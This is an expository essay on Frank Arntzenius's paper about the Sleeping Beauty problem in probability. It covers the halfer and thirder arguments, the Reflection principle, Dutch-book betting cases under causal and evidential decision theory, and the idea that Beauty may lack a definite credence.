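# Frank Arntzenius's "Reflections on Sleeping Beauty"

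## The Sleeping Beauty case and the arguments for one-half and one-third

Frank Arntzenius's *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* (2002) is a paper in the philosophy journal *Analysis* about a puzzle in probability. A woman will wake once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and on waking she must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. The standard answers are 1/2 and 1/3, and Arntzenius found neither case compelling. He argued that we cannot infer how confident she is from the bets she should accept, and that it may be best for her to have no definite degree of belief in heads. By 2003 he had come to accept 1/3.

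### The experiment

In the case Arntzenius describes, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday night and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that returns her mental state to what it was on Sunday night, so she never remembers an earlier waking, and a Tuesday waking feels exactly like a Monday one. She knows all of this in advance. How confident should she be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads?

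The puzzle had circulated for some years by then. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had seen such examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a version in an economics journal in 1997, gave reasons for two different answers and chose neither. Elga points out that the drug need not be real, since the puzzle is the same if Beauty merely believes that the experiment runs as described.

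A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident someone is in a claim. When Beauty wakes, she has three possibilities to divide her confidence among: heads and it is Monday (H1), tails and it is Monday (T1), and tails and it is Tuesday (T2). H1 and T1 differ in what happened in the world, because the coin fell differently. In T1 and T2 the coin lands the same way and the same two wakings take place, so they differ only in which of the two wakings this one is. A belief about who, where or when one is, such as "today is Monday", is a self-locating belief. Philosophers often model such beliefs with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one person and one time marked as "me" and "now".

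For ordinary beliefs there is a well-known rule of revision, conditionalization. On learning E, the new degree of belief in A should equal the old degree of belief in A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E)

Conditionalizing rules out possibilities and rescales the confidence given to the rest. Someone who learns that a fair die has landed above three, for example, should raise their confidence that it landed on an even number from 1/2 to 2/3, because two of the three remaining faces are even. Beauty's waking does not fit this pattern. On Sunday she was sure that it was Sunday, so she had no confidence that it was Monday or Tuesday. When she wakes, she is sure that it is not Sunday but unsure which of the other two days it is. Conditionalizing can never raise a degree of belief from zero, so the rule as it stands does not produce her new opinions, and the two sides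 have to argue for their answers by other means.

### What the Reflection Principle was for

The title of Arntzenius's paper presumably plays on a second rule, the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in *Belief and the Will* in 1984. It ties what someone believes now to what she expects to believe later. Write D0 for her degrees of belief now and Dt for those at a later time t. Then

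D0(X | Dt(X) = p) = p

Her present degree of belief in X should be p on the supposition that her later degree of belief in X will be p. So if she is certain that she will have degree of belief p tomorrow, she should have it today. Arntzenius adds the proviso that she expects no cognitive mishap in the meantime. For example, someone who expects to be drunk this evening and confident in her driving has no reason to share that confidence at noon.

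In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) illustrates the principle with a weather forecaster who announces at six in the evening that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50 percent. He will revise the figure overnight for the eight o'clock news, following procedures in his manual. Suppose that, under those procedures, every possible run of overnight data leads to a morning figure below 20 percent. Then the evening forecast is flawed whatever the weather does, because it was supposed to be the best available estimate of the morning figure and the procedures guarantee that it is too high. Van Fraassen's general form of the principle requires a present opinion to lie within the range of opinions one thinks one may come to have. The equation above follows from it for people whose degrees of belief are precise numbers and who know what those degrees are.

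Van Fraassen also knew an argument based on betting losses. Suppose a boy values one block at three marbles today, but knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. He can sell three marbles now for one block and buy them back later for nine, which leaves him eight blocks poorer. Similarly, a person who violates Reflection can be led to accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to defend the principle this way, because the argument involves an over-simple theory of decision as well as the theory of belief.

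Reflection is the weaker of the two rules, because anyone who revises her opinions only by conditionalizing also satisfies Reflection. Her present degree of belief is a weighted average of the ones she may move to. If she thinks she has a 40 percent chance of getting evidence that would take her to 0.8, and a 60 percent chance of getting evidence that would take her to 0.3, she must now be at 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5. Van Fraassen did not think that rationality requires conditionalizing, and he offered Reflection as part of an answer to what it does require.

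Forgetting was a problem for van Fraassen's Reflection principle from the start. William Talbott objected that a man who is sure he ate a croissant for breakfast today can foresee that in a year he will think it unlikely that he ate one on this particular day. Van Fraassen replied that in a year the man should have a definite opinion about how often he used to eat croissants, but an entirely vague one about any single day. An entirely vague opinion spans the whole range from 0 to 1, which includes his present certainty. For cases such as hypnosis and brain damage, van Fraassen argued instead that what someone says in such a state is not her opinion, so the principle does not apply. Richard Jeffrey preferred to amend the principle to cover only changes of mind that the person herself regards as reasonable. The proviso about mishaps is closer to Jeffrey's amendment than to van Fraassen's defence.

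### Elga's argument for one-third

A quick argument for 1/3 is that if the experiment were run a thousand times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails, so about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Elga mentions this reasoning, but his own argument compares the three possibilities two at a time, without using repetition or bets. P stands for the degrees of belief Beauty should have when she first wakes.

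He begins with the two tails possibilities. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would know that she was in T1 or T2. The two are alike from the inside, and every fact about the world is the same in both, so she should be equally confident of each. What she should believe on learning tails is what she should already believe given tails:

P(T1 | tails) = P(T2 | tails) = 1/2, which makes P(T1) equal to P(T2)

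Next he compares the two Monday possibilities, and for this he moves the toss. The researchers need to know how the coin landed only when they decide about Tuesday. They could just as well wake Beauty on Monday, put her back to sleep and toss the coin on Monday night. Elga holds that the change of schedule should make no difference to her confidence in heads. Now suppose that Beauty, on this schedule, learns that it is Monday. She is in H1 or T1, and heads is a claim about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Her degree of belief in it should surely be 1/2. So

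P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and hence P(H1) = P(T1)

All three are therefore equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/3. Beauty is in H1 exactly when the coin has landed heads, so her degree of belief in heads is 1/3 too.

The equality of T1 and T2 rests on a principle of indifference. Such principles are distrusted in probability theory because different ways of dividing the possibilities give different answers. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) defends a narrow version, on which a person should give equal degrees of belief to predicaments that feel the same if they belong to the same possible world. Without that restriction, she would have to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat as to being where she seems to be. The restriction also explains why the argument for 1/3 needs the step involving the Monday toss. H1 feels just like T1, but the narrow principle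 does not cover them because they belong to different worlds.

His defence of it runs through another coin. Researchers toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and then, however it lands, make a duplicate of a sleeping man called Al. In the morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. The toss had no effect on the copying, so the news "I am Al" should leave Al's confidence in heads at 10 percent. Elga claims that a stranger piece of news should leave it there as well: "either heads came up and I am Al, or tails came up and I am the duplicate." He concedes that this is the controversial step. To support it he imagines that the coin decides which of the two men wakes while the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes then knows exactly that either-or statement, and has learned nothing that bears on the toss. With HA for heads and being Al, TA for tails and being Al, and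 TD for tails and being the duplicate, the two claims give

P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)]

and so P(TA) = P(TD). Given tails, Al should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Al.

### The clash with Reflection

On Sunday, Beauty's degree of belief in heads is 1/2. If Elga is right, and Beauty knows that she will reason as she should, then she is also certain on Sunday that her degree of belief in heads on Monday will be 1/3. Conditioning on something she is already certain of doesn't change her degrees of belief, so D0(heads | D_Monday(heads) = 1/3) is still 1/2, but Reflection requires it to be 1/3. Elga thanks Ned Hall for pointing out the conflict.

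The proviso about mishaps does not obviously help, because the researchers give Beauty the drug only after the first waking, so nothing has gone wrong with her mind between Sunday night and Monday morning. Nor has she received new information, in Elga's sense of evidence that rules out some way the world might have been, because she knew all along that she would wake on Monday. Elga attributes the shift to a change in whether her position in time is relevant to the coin toss. On Sunday, what time it was made no difference to her confidence in heads. When she wakes, it does, because her confidence should be 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Her overall confidence is the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is, or 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

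Philosophers argued early on about whether the case counts against Reflection or against Elga. Bradley Monton (2002), in the same issue of *Analysis* as Arntzenius, looked for a way to rescue the principle through van Fraassen's treatment of forgetting. In doing so he found a gap in Elga's argument, but he still sided with 1/3. Few philosophers now defend the unrestricted principle. Spohn (2023) treats it as well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) proposed a version for people who lose information, in which a person defers to what her later self would think if that self also had her present evidence.

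### Lewis's argument for one-half

David Lewis replied to Elga in *Analysis* in 2001. Elga had used the framework of centred worlds from Lewis's earlier work on self-locating belief. Lewis died suddenly on Sunday 14 October that year, at the age of 60, according to Princeton University's *Philosophy professor David Lewis dies* (2001). Arntzenius's paper came out the following January and responds to the arguments of both Elga and Lewis.

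Lewis starts from Sunday, when Beauty's degree of belief in heads is 1/2. He holds that only new relevant evidence should change it. When she wakes, she learns that she is in H1, T1 or T2, but he thinks this is irrelevant to how the coin landed, since she would have woken either way. Her degree of belief in heads therefore stays at 1/2. He accepts Elga's claim that T1 and T2 deserve equal confidence, so each gets 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2 and conditionalizes, and her degree of belief in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

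| Beauty's degree of belief | Elga | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| H1: heads, Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| T1: tails, Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| T2: tails, Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Heads, once she learns it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Lewis rejects the premise that Beauty's degree of belief in heads should be 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday; he thinks it should then be 2/3. Elga rejects the premise that a degree of belief may change only in response to new relevant evidence. Those who agree with Elga's answer of 1/3 are called thirders, and those who answer 1/2 are called halfers, though not all halfers accept Lewis's 2/3.

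That 2/3 is the hard part of Lewis's position. He agreed that the timing of the toss makes no difference, so he did not avoid the result by insisting on a Sunday toss. On his view, Beauty can know on Monday afternoon that it is Monday and that a fair coin has not yet been tossed, and she should still think heads twice as likely as tails. Lewis had himself formulated the rule that belief should follow known chances, but the rule has an exception for evidence about the outcome from some other source, such as a reliable crystal ball. He thought "it is Monday" fell under this exception because Beauty learns from it that she is not now at a Tuesday waking, and Tuesday wakings happen only if the coin lands tails. Elga thinks this connection is irrelevant to a toss that has not yet happened.

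His own premise is intuitively appealing, though, and Elga relies on something like it in the Dr. Evil paper, where Al's credence in heads stays at 10 percent because waking has taught him nothing about the toss. Elga can say this and still defend 1/3 as Beauty's credence in heads, because the researchers copy Al however his coin lands, while Beauty wakes a second time only on tails. But a thirder still needs to explain when the premise holds and when it fails.

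Halfers can claim as an advantage that Beauty's degree of belief in heads is the same on Sunday as on waking, as Reflection requires. But on Lewis's numbers, she may still violate Reflection. Suppose the researchers promise on Sunday that, before Monday's waking ends, they will tell her what day it is. She is then certain on Sunday that her degree of belief in heads will soon be 2/3, although it is now 1/2.

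## The betting cases: why fair odds can differ from degree of belief

Betting is awkward for halfers because, in the long run, two-thirds of Beauty's wakings follow tails. Suppose someone offers her an even-money bet on heads at every waking. If her degree of belief in heads is 1/2, she will consider the bet fair, but if she keeps accepting it, she will lose about two bets for every one she wins. Arntzenius agreed that she should decline such bets, but he denied that she needs a degree of belief in heads below 1/2 to have a reason to decline.

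Arntzenius writes odds as n:m, where the bettor wins n dollars if she is right and loses m dollars if she is wrong. If her degree of belief in a claim is p, her expected gain is p × n − (1 − p) × m, and she breaks even when this is zero. The break-even odds are 1:1 if her degree of belief is 1/2, and 1:2 if it is 2/3, because she then thinks she is twice as likely to win $1 as to lose $2. In ordinary cases, then, we can infer a person's degree of belief from the odds she finds fair.

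### A fair coin with variable stakes

The inference fails if the size of the bet depends on the outcome. Suppose a person bets on tails at odds of 1:2. If the coin lands heads, her bet stakes $2 to win $1, and if it lands tails, it stakes $4 to win $2. The odds are the same either way, but she loses $2 on heads and wins $2 on tails. With a fair coin her expected gain is 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $2 = 0, so 1:2 are her break-even odds. Someone who inferred her degree of belief from these odds would conclude that she is 2/3 confident of tails, but she knows that the coin is fair and is 1/2 confident. Jamie Dreier had essentially the same example first, and Arntzenius's paper credits him under the spelling "Dreyer".

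If Beauty bets on tails at 1:2 each time she wakes, she risks $2 to win $1 on each bet. If the coin lands heads, she makes one bet and loses $2. If it lands tails, she makes two bets and wins $2 in total. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, a halfer can regard 1:2 as the fair odds on tails without being any more confident of tails than of heads.

The person with the variable stakes makes a single decision that settles everything she stands to win or lose, whereas Beauty decides separately at each waking and, when she decides at one, cannot change her decision at the other. It is therefore not obvious that Beauty should count both bets when she considers whether to accept one.

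### Dormant Belle

Arntzenius illustrates this problem by adding a second sleeper, Dormant Belle, who goes through the same experiment as Beauty. At each waking the researchers offer each woman a bet on tails at odds of 2:3, but they mix up the payments. Each woman receives the result of her own first bet and, if tails led to a second round, the result of the other woman's last bet.

If both women always accept, each gets $4 on tails ($2 from her own first bet and $2 from the other's last bet) and loses $3 on heads. Each can expect to gain 1/2 × $4 − 1/2 × $3 = $0.50. If only Beauty accepts, she wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads, so she can expect to lose $0.50. Belle risks nothing and collects $2 on tails from Beauty's last bet, so she can expect to gain $1. The table gives Beauty's expected payoff first and Belle's second.

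| | Belle accepts | Belle declines |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty accepts | +$0.50, +$0.50 | −$0.50, +$1 |
| Beauty declines | +$1, −$0.50 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Here, cooperating means accepting. Beauty does 50 cents better by declining, whether or not Belle accepts, and the same is true of Belle. But if both decline, each misses the 50 cents she would have had if both had accepted.

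Now suppose the two women are psychological twins, so each can be confident the other will choose as she does. Evidential decision theorists hold that a person should choose the act that would be the best news, including what it indicates about other choices. If Beauty accepts, that is a sign that Belle accepts too, and the news is worth $0.50. The news that she declines is worth nothing, so on this view she should accept. Causal decision theorists hold that she should choose the act with the best expected effects. Her choice has no effect on Belle's, however alike they are, so on this view she should decline.

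Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday are also twins, and more alike than any two women could be, because the drug leaves her unable to tell the two wakings apart. In the original experiment she keeps all the winnings, but her choice at one waking doesn't cause her choice at the other.

### Break-even odds for halfers and thirders

The odds at which Beauty should be willing to bet therefore depend on her decision theory as well as on her degree of belief. Let h be her degree of belief in heads, and suppose that at each waking she can bet on tails at n:m. A strict causal theorist counts only what the present act brings about, which is the result of the present bet:

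(1 − h) × n − h × m

An evidential theorist reasons that if the coin landed tails, accepting now is a sign that she accepts at the other waking as well, so that she wins twice:

(1 − h) × 2n − h × m

Setting each expression to zero gives the break-even odds.

| Degree of belief in heads | Decision theory | Break-even odds on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | strict causal | 1:1 |
| 1/2 | evidential | 1:2 |
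| 1/3 | causal | 1:2 |
| 1/3 | evidential | 1:4 |

We can check these figures against what Beauty would plan on Sunday, when halfers and thirders agree that her degree of belief in heads is 1/2. A plan to accept every bet on tails has an expected value of 1/2 × 2n − 1/2 × m, which is zero when n:m is 1:2. Causal and evidential decision theorists can also agree on this value, because the plan covers both wakings.

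Two of the four combinations do well and two lose money. A causal halfer will bet on heads at 3:2, since she expects to gain 50 cents from each bet. But she wins $3 on heads and loses $2 twice on tails, an average loss of 50 cents per experiment. An evidential thirder will bet on tails at 1:3. She loses $3 on heads and wins only $2 in total on tails, so she also loses an average of 50 cents. If we know only that Beauty treats 1:2 as fair, we can't tell whether she is an evidential halfer or a causal thirder.

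Arntzenius also mentions a "counterfactual" decision theory, on which Beauty weighs what would happen if she accepted the bet. This theory gives her the same odds as the evidential one if she thinks that, were she to accept now, she would also accept at the other waking.

### Hitchcock's Dutch book

Two years later, Christopher Hitchcock argued in *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) that betting does settle the question, in favour of 1/3. His argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that the bettor finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee her a loss. A bookmaker offers Beauty an even-money bet of $15 on tails on Sunday, then an even-money bet of $10 on heads at each waking. A halfer who bets at her degree of belief should find each bet fair, and a small sweetener would make her eager to accept them.

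| | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$15 | +$10 | none | −$5 |
| Tails | +$15 | −$10 | −$10 | −$5 |

Hitchcock's bookmaker has no information that Beauty lacks. He could go through the same wakings, take the same drug, and still offer the same bets. Without this condition, thirders can lose too. A bookmaker could sell Beauty a $15 ticket on Sunday that pays $30 on heads, and then, on Monday only, a $20 ticket that pays $30 on tails. A thirder would buy both and lose $5 either way. But this works only if someone makes sure that she gets the second offer on Monday and never on Tuesday. If she bought that ticket at every waking, she would gain $5 on tails.

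Hitchcock's own Dutch book passes this test, but it works only against causal halfers. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, used Arntzenius's point against it, as Conitzer (2015) recounts in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. An evidential halfer expects 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5 from the waking bet, because she would lose it twice on tails. She refuses it and is left with a fair bet from Sunday. The causal halfer, in the first row of the table of odds, loses $5.

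There is also a Dutch book for the last row. Zhang (2026) presents it in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, using Rachael Briggs's numbers. Beauty bets $15 on heads at even money on Sunday, and at each waking she can bet on tails to win $5 or lose $20. An evidential thirder expects 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = 0 from the waking bets, so she accepts them if the bookmaker adds a few cents. She then loses $5, less those few cents, whether the coin lands heads (+15 − 20) or tails (−15 + 10).

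A sure loss normally counts as a sign of irrationality, but causal halfers have a reply, which Wolfgang Schwarz gave in a 2008 blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. In his version, Beauty can buy a $40 ticket at each waking, and each ticket pays $100 on heads. If she is sure that she buys at any other waking, she can expect to lose $10 over the whole experiment if she buys now and $20 if she doesn't. If she is sure that she doesn't buy at any other waking, she can expect to gain $10 if she buys now and nothing if she doesn't. Buying improves her expected result by $10 in both cases, so this is the twins' dilemma again. Schwarz concludes that she should buy the ticket and accept the loss, since she can never control more than one of her choices at a time.

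If he is right, then a causal halfer's losses are no evidence against her degree of belief. But then, as Yamada argues in *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, causal thirders can't treat their own good results as evidence for theirs. Both the long-run argument for 1:2 and Hitchcock's add up the results of several decisions, and a causal theorist thinks each decision should be judged only by its own effects. Thirders need causal theory to arrive at 1:2, but once they adopt it they have to give up their reasons for thinking 1:2 was right. Yamada rejects causal theory, and so regards their adopting it as "a happy mistake". A causal thirder might answer that on Sunday she would have chosen to bet at 1:2, but that is a different decision from the one she faces when she wakes.

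### Bets that exist only when they lose

Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, also replied to Hitchcock. Their diagnosis is close to the one Arntzenius had published in the same journal four years earlier, though they do not list his paper in their bibliography. They argue that fair odds can differ from degree of belief because the bets are linked to the outcome. Beauty gets an extra bet on heads only when the coin has landed tails, and she cannot tell this from the offer.

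Their clearest example involves forged money. Someone tosses a fair coin and then offers you a bet on heads. If the coin landed heads, a trickster has swapped all the money, yours and the bookmaker's, for worthless copies that neither of you can detect. If it landed tails, the money is real. You have no reason to change your degree of belief in heads from 1/2, but you should refuse the bet at any odds, because any money you win will be fake and any money you lose will be real.

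A second example is closer to Beauty's situation. If the coin lands tails, you receive two real offers of a bet on heads. If it lands heads, you receive one real offer and hallucinate another, in an order you do not know. When you seem to receive an offer, you should assign probability 1/4 to each of four possibilities: the first offer on tails, the second offer on tails, the real offer on heads and the hallucinated offer on heads. At even money with stake s, accepting is worth 1/4 × (−s − s + s + 0) = −s/4. You should therefore decline, even though your degree of belief in heads is still 1/2.

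Bradley and Leitgeb think it is a small step from this case to Sleeping Beauty, replacing the hallucination with sleep and adding amnesia, but the step changes the calculation. During a hallucinated offer you are awake and deciding whether to bet, so part of your confidence in heads goes to the possibility that the bet is worthless. When Beauty is asleep on Tuesday she isn't deciding anything, so for a halfer the single heads waking keeps its full probability of 1/2. Her present even-money bet is then worth 1/2 × s − 1/2 × s = 0, and a causal halfer will accept it if offered a small bonus. To conclude that she should refuse, Bradley and Leitgeb have to add up the Monday and Tuesday bets, which a strict causal theorist will not do. Arntzenius's account is better here because it makes the choice of decision theory explicit.

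Yamada objects instead that fair odds can differ from degree of belief without anything as strange as a hallucination. If a government refunds half of every losing stake, a bettor can reasonably risk $1 to win 50 cents on a fair coin. The two differ whenever being wrong costs more or less than the stake on that bet.

Draper and Pust were not convinced by Bradley and Leitgeb, but they had their own worries about Hitchcock's Dutch book and built another. In theirs, the bookmaker makes his second offer after telling Beauty that it is Monday. If she follows Lewis, she is then 2/3 confident of heads, so she will risk $10 on heads to win $6. If she has also bet $8 on tails at even money on Sunday, she loses $2 whichever way the coin fell. Evidential reasoning doesn't prevent the loss, because she bets only once after waking. The book doesn't work against "double halfers", who keep their degree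 of belief in heads at 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday. Yamada prefers their position because of these bets, but admits that it requires departing from conditionalization.

Other writers have kept trying to infer Beauty's degree of belief from her best betting strategy. In *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, Abramowitz (2025) lets her bet a fraction of her wealth at even money and asks which fraction makes her wealth grow fastest over many experiments. She should bet nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails at each waking, as would someone who had a degree of belief of 2/3 in tails and treated each bet separately. A halfer can accept this strategy without concluding that Beauty's degree of belief in tails is 2/3, since the calculation starts from a fair coin and the number of bets still depends on how it lands.

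### Conitzer's book against evidential bettors

Briggs had proved that evidential halfers are not vulnerable to a Dutch book, but the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer dropped this assumption. In his case Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and only the colour of her room varies. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. As before, on Tuesday she does not remember Monday.

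Suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out one of the four equally likely results of the two tosses, black on Monday and grey on Tuesday. Each of the other three contains exactly one white waking, so she should give each a probability of 1/3. Halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree about this. In two of the three, the second coin landed "opposite", so she is 2/3 confident that it did.

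On Sunday the bookmaker sells her a $20 ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Then, whenever she wakes in a white or a black room, he offers her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | +$22 | −$20 |
| Waking tickets | −$24, once | +$9, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

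Everyone should buy the Sunday ticket. In the white room, a causal theorist values the waking ticket at 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2 and declines. An evidential theorist reasons that if she buys here, she would also buy in a black room, so she values the ticket at 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4 and accepts. She accepts in a black room for the same reason, so she loses $2 in every case, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

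Her reasoning goes wrong because she counts what she would make in black rooms but not what she would lose in them. A black-room ticket loses only if Monday was black and Tuesday is grey, and waking in a white room has ruled that out.

The argument has to assume that Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, although she has different information in each. An evidential theorist could deny this and hold that her choice is evidence only about occasions when she has exactly the same information. Conitzer finds that hard to believe. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. And if a brain scan had shown Beauty that a room's colour makes no difference to how she decides, it would be odd for her to treat her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in a black one. The Dutch book needs only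 one such case to succeed.

Zhang relies on evidential theory to defend 1/2 and does not discuss this case. Part of Zhang's argument is that causal theory normally applies when what our choice cannot affect is in the past, whereas on Monday Beauty's Tuesday choice is still to come. But the drug prevents her from influencing that choice as surely as if she had already made it. An evidential halfer bets at the right odds in the original experiment, where nothing distinguishes one waking from another, but loses when a coloured wall distinguishes them.

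## The memory reset: why Beauty might have no definite degree of belief

On Sunday, Beauty can work out which bets to take when she wakes. It is harder to say what she should believe when she wakes, and Arntzenius thought the drug was the reason. Someone whose mind is reset overnight cannot revise her beliefs properly, and Beauty knows in advance that this may happen to her.

### A malfunction she can foresee

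Someone who takes no drug can keep track of the days. On Sunday night she is sure that she will next wake on Monday, so when she wakes she is certain that it is Monday. A day later she remembers Monday and is certain that it is Tuesday. Conditionalization extends naturally to this case. When she learns E, her degree of belief in A should equal the probability she earlier assigned to A being true now, given that E would be true now.

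Beauty cannot follow this rule throughout if the coin lands tails. If she is certain on Monday that it is Monday, the reset makes her certain on Tuesday that it is Monday. If she is unsure on Monday what day it is, she has already departed from the rule. Arntzenius traces the puzzle to this foreseeable failure rather than to self-locating belief. A similar problem could arise for a juror who knows that a drug may return her opinion of the defendant to what it was before the trial. If she could not tell whether this had happened yet, she would not know how far to trust her present opinion, even though her question is whether the defendant is guilty, not what day it is.

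Arntzenius used the diagnosis against both standard arguments, because each assumes that Beauty can update normally throughout. Elga asks what she would believe if she learned that it was Monday, or that the coin had landed tails, and works backwards to what she should believe on waking. This requires her to conditionalize on the news. Elga could answer that nothing interferes with her mind between her waking and the news, but he also needs her to have precise degrees of belief when she wakes. Monton (2002), in *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian*, identified this as a gap in the argument, because Elga lets P stand for her degrees of belief on waking and so assumes that a single set of numbers describes them.

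Lewis assumes that only new relevant evidence can change a degree of belief. According to Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Arntzenius pointed out that Lewis must also assume that Beauty has lost no information since Sunday. In Monton's example of information loss, Fred wakes in a windowless room, sees that his clock reads 11 a.m. and is confident that it is light outside. He then drops the clock and forgets whether it read a.m. or p.m. He should now be less confident that it is light, though he has learned nothing that counts against it.

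Lewis said that the drug cannot bear on what Beauty should believe when she wakes on Monday, because it erases her memory only after that. But when she wakes, Beauty does not know that it is Monday. Lewis himself has her assign a probability of 1/4 to its being Tuesday, in which case the erasure has already happened. If she could ignore the erasure, she would wake up certain that it was Monday.

Monton illustrates this loss in a footnote. Suppose Beauty counts time in 24-hour periods that start at 11 a.m. She falls asleep at 11 p.m. on Sunday and wakes at 9 a.m. on Monday, so she is still in the same period. She knew which period it was when she fell asleep, and now she does not. Nobody has given her the drug yet, so she has lost the information only because, for all she knows, the drug has already erased her memory of an earlier waking.

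### Limiting the damage

Since Beauty cannot be sure of updating properly, Arntzenius looked for the best way to limit the damage. One option is to follow the ordinary rule as far as it goes and be certain on waking that it is Monday. She would then be right at the first waking and, if the coin landed tails, wrong at the second. Being certain, she would risk $1,000 to win $1 on a bet at each waking that it is Monday. On heads she would win $1, but on tails she would win $1 on Monday and lose $1,000 on Tuesday, so her expected loss on Sunday is $499.

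Beauty's mind is sound on Sunday, so she can trust the plan she makes then, which treats 1:2 as the break-even odds on tails. This suggests a second option of choosing whatever degree of belief will make her bet that way when she wakes. According to the table of break-even odds, that degree of belief is 1/3 if she is a causal decision theorist and 1/2 if she is an evidential one.

Arntzenius rejected this. Causal and evidential decision theory are theories of how to choose, so switching between them should not change one's view of a coin. Suppose Beauty is a causal thirder who bets at 1:2, and a lecture converts her to evidential theory. If she keeps her degree of belief at 1/3, her break-even odds on tails move to 1:4, and she will start taking bets that lose money on average. If she keeps her betting odds, her degree of belief in heads has to rise to 1/2, even though the lecture was not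 about the coin. He thought that neither should change, but no number lets both stay the same. Perhaps, then, it is best for her to have no definite degree of belief in heads, even though she knows which bets to take.

This last step is open to doubt. Arntzenius found no number that was independent of Beauty's decision theory, but he was looking for one that would produce the right bets. He himself argues that bets do not reveal degrees of belief in a case like this. If so, we should expect bets not to single out a number even if there is one. Her evidence or the aim of having accurate beliefs might still determine it. His proposal therefore depends heavily on his criticism of Elga and Lewis, who had tried to find the number without using bets. If one of their arguments can be repaired, his case for having no number fails.

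### Belief that varies with decision theory

Briggs accepts the result that Arntzenius found unacceptable, which is that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Briggs argued for this in a doctoral thesis and again in a 2010 article, *Putting a Value on Beauty*. Part of the argument is that a bookmaker can exploit causal halfers and evidential thirders. The rest concerns accuracy and does not involve money.

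The Brier score measures how inaccurate a degree of belief is. It is the square of the distance between the degree of belief and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If Beauty's degree of belief in heads is c, she scores (1 − c)² at a waking after heads and c² at each waking after tails. Lower scores are better. Before the toss, her expected score depends on how she treats the two tails wakings:

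Total: 1/2 × (1 − c)² + 1/2 × 2c², which is lowest when c = 1/3

Average: 1/2 × (1 − c)² + 1/2 × c², which is lowest when c = 1/2

Briggs argues that causal theorists should use Beauty's total accuracy across her wakings. Her opinion at one waking has no effect on how accurate she is at the other, so each waking should count equally. For an evidential theorist, her opinion now is decisive evidence that she has the same opinion at the other waking. Her accuracy at one waking therefore already represents her accuracy at both, and adding the two would give tails too much weight.

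A causal halfer need not accept the first half of this. If her present opinion affects only her present accuracy, she should weight H1, T1 and T2 by how likely she thinks she is to be in each. For her, these weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the best value of c is again 1/2. The total score instead gives all three equal weight, which matches the thirder's view that they are equally likely.

Briggs anticipates Arntzenius's complaint and admits that it might seem bizarre for views about how to act to influence beliefs about a coin. Briggs replies that most arguments for having degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability already appeal to something practical, such as avoiding a sure loss. This is a fair point about why anyone should have coherent degrees of belief, but those arguments do not usually imply that two people with the same evidence should disagree about a coin because they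 disagree about how to choose.

In the thesis, Briggs also finds a reason to favour thirders over halfers. Under the Halfer Rule, Beauty conditionalizes her beliefs about the world on what she learns about the world, and ignores how many wakings each possibility contains. Under the Thirder Rule, she also multiplies each possibility by the number of wakings in it that might be the present one, and then rescales. Michael Titelbaum's case of Technicolor Beauty raises a problem for the Halfer Rule. A friend rolls a die and arranges for Beauty to see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday if it lands odd, and the other way round if it lands even. If she wakes and sees red, she can rule out heads with an even number. The other three results of coin and die are still equally likely, so by the Halfer Rule her degree of belief in heads is now 1/3. Blue paper would also have turned her from a halfer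 into a thirder, though the colour should not matter. Briggs counts this as a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to prefer causal to evidential decision theory.

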